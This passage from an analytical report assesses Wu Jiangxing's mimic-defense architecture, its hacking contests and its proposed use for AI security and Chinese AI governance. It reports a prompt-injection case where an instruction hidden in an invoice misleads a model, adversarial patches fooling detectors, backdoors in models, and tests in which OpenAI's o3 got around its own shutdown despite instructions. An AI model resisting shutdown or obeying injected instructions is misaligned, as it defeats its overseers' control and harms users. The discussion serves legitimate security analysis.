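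They could still lead Huawei and ZTE to each build a version of the same network function. An operator could then run both as executors and get more variety than one supplier is likely to offer. But the two competitors would have to accept a common interface, and the operator would have to pay both. An order for such a system would be far better evidence of adoption than a signing ceremony.

At the November briefing, the organizers said the conference would unveil a base station with endogenous security, but that product may also have been delayed. 沈's account of the opening mentions the car and three other new systems but no base station, although the contest had a track for small pre-6G base stations.

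### What the contest can show

The "Qiangwang" mimic-defense contest, named after a Chinese phrase for "strong network", invites hackers to attack mimic systems in public. The older Qiangwang Cup, which Wu's former university helps run in Zhengzhou, is a separate, general hacking competition, and its results have no bearing on mimic defense. 郑州晚报's *十载筑强网 AI来参战 第十届“强网杯”32支战队郑州巅峰对决* (2026) reports that 3,206 teams entered the Cup's tenth edition.

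The mimic-defense contest is smaller. Nearly 600 teams, 124 of them international, signed up for the online qualifying round of the ninth edition, with foreign contestants from 31 countries. The final had six tracks, including connected cars, satellite links and communications for low-flying aircraft, plus a separate competition in designing secure systems. The organizers took the targets from real hardware and software and streamed the event live. The number of entrants is a poor measure of how hard anyone attacked the final targets, since most teams presumably did not get past the qualifying round.

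沈 gives no scoring rules or results, and a result would be hard to interpret without the rules. If a team scores only by changing the system's output, a target can survive the contest while leaking its data. If a team can score by compromising one executor, the attackers may win even though the arbiter worked perfectly.

Even a clean record would leave considerable doubt. Suppose that 30 equally skilled teams attack a target independently and all fail. At the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with a nearly 10% chance that the next such team will succeed. It is even weaker evidence about a foreign intelligence service, which can spend a year on one target and tamper with components before delivery. Contestants also have a reason to hold back flaws that work against several widely used products at once, since such flaws are very valuable and using one in a contest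 may reveal it to the organizers.

The new tests for common-mode vulnerabilities are an improvement because they address the design's main weakness. Contestants in earlier editions could have used a shared flaw, but a target may have survived only because nobody found one. In a dedicated test, the organizers could put the same flaw in two or three executors and see whether rotation limits the damage. Such a test would not measure how often real products have a shared flaw.

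A more informative contest would include a control. The organizers could give the same teams equal time to attack the same software as a single version and as a mimic system, then publish how many attacks succeeded against each. Without this comparison, observers can't tell whether a target survived because of the voting or because its makers chose good software. Wu told the November briefing that his theory offers a measurable way to assess resilience, so he should not object in principle to publishing such numbers.

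The contestants are independent of Wu, but the organizers choose the targets and the rules. The contest is also part of a conference run by a laboratory that promotes his work. Outsiders may have run some of the product tests that Wu's team lists, but the list gives no names or methods, so nobody can tell. Comleader's sales and stock figures have the clearest outside check so far, because accountants and the company's sponsoring broker reviewed them, but they don't measure security.

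## What bearing does his work have on the security and governance of AI?

Wu claims that attackers are using AI to break into ordinary computer systems faster than people can defend them. He also claims that AI systems themselves have endogenous security problems, and that his architecture can contain them. There is good evidence for the first claim, though not all of it favors mimic defense. The second is still closer to a research proposal.

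### AI as the attacker

In October 2026 Wu told an industry conference in Beijing that autonomous AI attacks were surpassing what human experts can do, both in finding flaws and in planning attacks. According to 东方财富网's *邬江兴：AI驱动的智能自主攻击正在超越人类专家能力边界* (2026), he proposes a "science of construction", in which makers build security into digital systems as they design and manufacture them.

Events in 2026 support Wu's argument that security cannot depend on patching in time. In April the American company Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find software flaws on its own. In September Huawei's cybersecurity chief, Yang Xiaoning, said that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack had shrunk to 1.1 days, as 大众新闻's *AI向前，安全必须先行* (2026) reports. At that speed, an operator who takes a week to test and install a patch is exposed for most of that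 week.

However, AI also makes mimic systems easier to attack. In the earlier example, the attacker had a 10% chance against any one executor, and a majority vote among three cut this to 2.8%. If AI raises the chance against each executor to 30%, the vote cuts it only to 21.6%. At 60%, the attacker is more likely to succeed against three executors (64.8%) than against one. These figures are upper bounds, as before. But Wu relies on attacks against several unlike executors being hard to coordinate, and AI agents that can work on all of them at once presumably make this easier.

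Wu expects AI to help defenders too. 邬, 邹 and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Engineering*, propose using generative AI to produce more varied executors, adjust the defense when outputs disagree, and lower the cost of building and configuring the system. That would ease two of the main practical problems with DHR, the shortage of suitable executors and the expense. But they report no experiment testing the proposal, and a single AI model that writes three versions of a program may well make the same mistake in all three.

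Purple Mountain Laboratories showed a related product in December 2026, a platform that generates websites and removes flaws while it writes the code. 沈 writes that the platform can also "adjudicate" attacks while the site is running, which suggests that it compares versions in some way. He does not say how many versions there are or whether the same model writes them.

### What Wu thinks is wrong with AI

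Wu spoke about AI's own flaws in January 2026 at a conference in Chengdu on China's grading scheme for operators' systems. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (马, 2026) reports that he called generative AI's basic defect an uncertain safety boundary, meaning that nobody can say exactly where safe behavior ends.

He finds this uncertainty at two levels. An AI model runs on ordinary computers and operating systems, which all have unavoidable flaws. The model adds flaws of its own because it learns statistical patterns from data. Wu's circle describes these as three inabilities: a model cannot explain its answers, cannot check whether they are right, and reasons poorly about situations unlike those in its training data.

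Wu also cites OpenAI research as mathematical proof that "hallucination", in which a model makes up false statements, is inevitable. If he means *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) by Kalai and colleagues, he overstates their result. They argue that statistical pressures in training lead models to make errors, but that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when it is unsure.

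Wu concludes from this account that better data, training and model design can reduce the uncertainty but never remove it. Human supervisors cannot keep up with so many AI systems. He also sees little use in red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, because most AI failures are "endogenous failures without an attacker". One example is a chatbot that invents a legal case for an honest user.

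This distinction is useful and fits DHR's original purpose, since an arbiter treats accidents and attacks alike. But it supports adding other tests to red-teaming, not giving up red-teaming. Testers can also compare a model's ordinary answers with a set of known facts, without an attacker or a second model.

### Several models and one arbiter

To apply DHR to AI, engineers would use different models as the executors. Suppose a company's AI assistant must decide whether to pay an invoice. The input agent sends the invoice to three models from different developers. Two propose paying 500 yuan to the supplier's usual account, while the third, misled by an instruction hidden in the invoice, proposes a different account. The arbiter approves the majority's payment, and the scheduler replaces the third model. Wu and colleagues say that such a framework turns poisoned training data, backdoors and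 undiscoverable flaws into errors that the system can mask or correct.

The case is strongest for the software that runs the models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, gives an example in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). Many organizations run the Chinese model DeepSeek on their own machines with a program called Ollama, which by default opened a network port that required no password. An attacker could use that port to feed users false information. If only one of three executors ran on Ollama, the other two could outvote it, although the attacker might still steal any data that executor received.

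Flaws in the models themselves are harder to contain. Supporters of DHR tested the idea on about 10,000 photographs in five categories. They processed the photographs in several ways, such as by bringing out edges or textures, and trained a separate copy of the same standard network on each version. Then they altered test images to fool one of the networks. When that network's accuracy fell below 1%, others still classified more than 90% of the images correctly.

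This shows that an attack on one model need not work on the others, but the attackers in the experiment were not trying to fool the others. In a more realistic test by the same team, a person held up a printed patch designed to hide people from one object detector. The patch also fooled a second detector, and only the third detected the person. The researchers count this as a success for using several models, yet a majority vote would have missed the person. They also entered a group of detectors in an earlier mimic-defense contest and report that it resisted attack, but they had shown the contestants only one of the group's models.

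Independent evidence on language models is less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture tended to make similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. A buyer who chooses the three best models may therefore get less protection from the vote than expected from their separate scores.

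A newer model from the same developer may not add much variety either. CAICT cites a Tsinghua University study that found 46.6% of the Chinese vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT models was contaminated, and says the contaminated vocabulary carried over into GPT-5.

Free text is also hard for the arbiter to compare. Three correct answers to a medical question may have almost no sentences in common, while a dangerous answer may differ from a safe one only by the word "not". The arbiter would probably need its own language model to judge whether the answers mean the same thing. That model can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to mislead it through the text it is comparing. Engineers can avoid much of this by comparing more exact outputs, such as a payment, a yes-or-no decision or the result of running code, but this leaves out much of what people use chatbots for.

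Replacing a faulty executor also works less well with AI. A technician can rebuild a compromised web server from a clean copy, but if a model learned a backdoor in training, every copy has it, and removing it may take expensive retraining.

### When all the models want the same thing

Voting offers no protection against an unwanted goal that all the models share. CAICT cites tests by Palisade Research, an American group, in which OpenAI's o3 model got around its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow it. If three models each did this independently 7% of the time, a majority would do it in only 1.4% of cases. But developers use similar training methods, so the same situations may lead all three to resist. Their outputs would then agree, and the arbiter would let the action through.

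Wu's axiom assumes that the participants do not collude, but models with the same goal could all make the same choice without communicating. Requiring unanimous approval for dangerous actions would stop more isolated failures than a majority vote, but it would also block more legitimate actions and would not help against models that share a goal. DHR might limit the damage from one badly trained model, but it is not a method for training a good one, and agreement among a group of models does not show that they are safe.

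### Measuring the safety of AI

Wu's other proposal for AI is better testing. He argued in Chengdu that the country that uses AI most widely will win the international competition in it, and that distrust stands in the way. Users need to know how safe a system is, industries such as power and finance need to know how bad its mistakes could be and who is liable, and regulators need something to measure. 马 reports that he therefore wants credible safety standards modeled on the car industry's. According to 沈, the measurable resilience tests he promised in November were also meant for AI systems.

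The comparison with cars is sensible, but a crash test works on a car of any design, while an AI version of his team's white-box test could favor systems with several models. In the reported talks, Wu does not explain what his tests would measure in an AI system or what score would count as safe.

CAICT is already building tests that do not depend on the architecture. With more than 30 other organizations, it runs a benchmark that has over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods. It also concedes that the industry has no agreed way to test safety, so Wu's complaint is fair.

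### "Endogenous" in AI governance

Chinese officials use Wu's word "endogenous" when they write about AI, but mostly to describe dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a set of official guidelines published in September 2024, divides risks into those "endogenous" to AI technology and those that arise in its application. The September 2025 revision added a third group for wider effects on society. Both classifications are closer to Wu's idea of an endogenous security *problem* than to his architecture, and neither depends on that architecture. Gu and colleagues also used the word in this sense in their chapter on AI.

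*面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 and colleagues, 2026) makes the same division between endogenous and application security for language models. Fang Binxing co-wrote both this paper and that chapter. *人工智能内生安全治理及发展趋势研究* (桂, 2024) uses "endogenous" more favorably, for qualities that developers should strengthen in AI, including stability, explainability and transparency, none of which is a kind of redundancy.

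CAICT distinguishes "endogenous" risks, such as poisoned data and hallucination, from "derived" ones, such as misuse and emotional dependence on chatbots. It comes close to Wu's reasoning when it says that patch-style protection has to change and that defenders must prepare for unknown risks as well as known flaws. But it does not mention Wu or DHR, or call for redundant architectures. It recommends cleaner data, safety training, red-teaming, access controls, filters and monitoring, several of which Wu considers inadequate on their own.

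The closest design to his that CAICT describes is a check on AI that schedules work in coal mines. The model's decision must be confirmed against a set of safety rules written by experts. Like mimic defense, this check compares two different systems, but it requires someone to know the rules in advance.

The police ministry's grading scheme could matter more for Wu than any of these documents. At the Chengdu conference, 30 organizations working under the ministry's guidance released a white paper on extending the scheme to generative AI. If the scheme required critical AI services to compare several models, mimic defense would gain a place in compulsory rules, which it now lacks. Wu was invited to speak, which shows that the organizers were interested in his views, but not that the white paper adopts them.

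Companies use "endogenous" in yet another sense. In September 2026 the AI security laboratory of Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, released an "endogenous" guardrail called SingProbe. According to 智东西's *蚂蚁开源大模型安全内生护栏SingProbe Infra，已适配29个主流开源模型* (2026), it is a probe inside a single model that reads signals the model already produces while writing an answer. It keeps updating scores for the user's intent, the safety of the answer and the risk of hallucination, so the application can stop the answer halfway or start again.

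Ant measured an overhead of less than 0.5% during text generation with one of its models, whereas running three models of similar size would roughly triple the computing bill. In a medical trial, a version that also intervened in risky passages corrected 25.03% of the answers the original model had got wrong. But the probe has no second model to compare with, and its developers had to decide beforehand which risks to look for. "Endogenous" here means only that the guardrail sits inside the model. Liu Dayiheng, the head of Alibaba's Qwen models, used the word in a similar way at the Wuzhen internet conference in November, when he said that open models lack an outer safety net and have to rely on their own "endogenous" abilities (赵, 2026, *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全*).

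### Other answers to AI-driven attacks

Other prominent Chinese experts agree with Wu that AI has made the old defenses too slow, but many want better ways of finding flaws and attackers. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, argues that China needs its own equivalent of Mythos. He told 马 (2026) in *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* that without a new response China would suffer a "second one-way transparency", in which others could see the flaws in its systems while it could not. He expects attacks on infrastructure to rise sharply over the next few years, so he wants China to find and patch its own flaws first. At the same conference in June, Chinese security firms, suppliers of domestic technology and infrastructure operators started "Rock Shield", a joint program that resembles Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and other American companies use Mythos to find and fix flaws in critical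 software.

Zhou has a commercial interest in this, as Wu's partners do in mimic defense. Wu's standard reply would be that no search finds every flaw, which is true, but Zhou only needs to find the flaws that attackers would find. If powerful models tend to find the same flaws, a good Chinese model could find many of those a foreign one would. This similarity, which makes a vote among models less reliable, would then help a defender who searches first. This works only if the Chinese model is about as capable as the attacker's and operators install the patches quickly.

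The two approaches can also support each other. In the earlier example with a shared flaw, the attacker had a 7.7% chance against three executors. Finding and fixing enough shared flaws to halve that part of the risk would lower the total to 5.2%, slightly better than the 5.8% achieved by adding two more executors.

Wu Hequan, another member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is more concerned with speed. He compares traditional security work to putting out fires, which was tolerable when the attackers were human. Against large numbers of AI agents, he says, defenders will always react slightly too late, so they should use AI to hunt for intruders, spot anomalies and respond automatically. Mimic defense also responds automatically, without having to recognize the attack. But AI-assisted hunting could catch an intruder who logs in with a stolen password or quietly copies data, which mimic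 defense's arbiter may never detect.

Speakers at the October conference in Beijing also differed over how far to trust AI, according to 东方财富网's *AI重塑攻防格局 安全行业求解“智能原生”新范式* (2026). Jin Haimin of the bank ICBC described AI tools already in use for checking code and detecting attacks. Xin Yaozhong, formerly of State Grid, wanted clear limits on where the power system may use AI, because trial and error is unacceptable in industrial control. Zhang Yunyong of the telecom operator China Unicom came closest to Wu in saying that security must be built in from the first day, but he worried mainly about authorized AI systems doing harm. NSFOCUS, the security company that hosted the conference, promoted a language model for detecting and handling threats, along with layered protection for AI systems.

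Even companies that work with Wu's laboratory prefer other technologies. ZTE signed an agreement with the laboratory in December. A month earlier in Wuzhen, ZTE's chair, Fang Rong, had named trusted computing and federated learning, which trains models without pooling the data, among the technologies the company uses to keep AI safe. In Zhao's account, she did not mention mimic defense.
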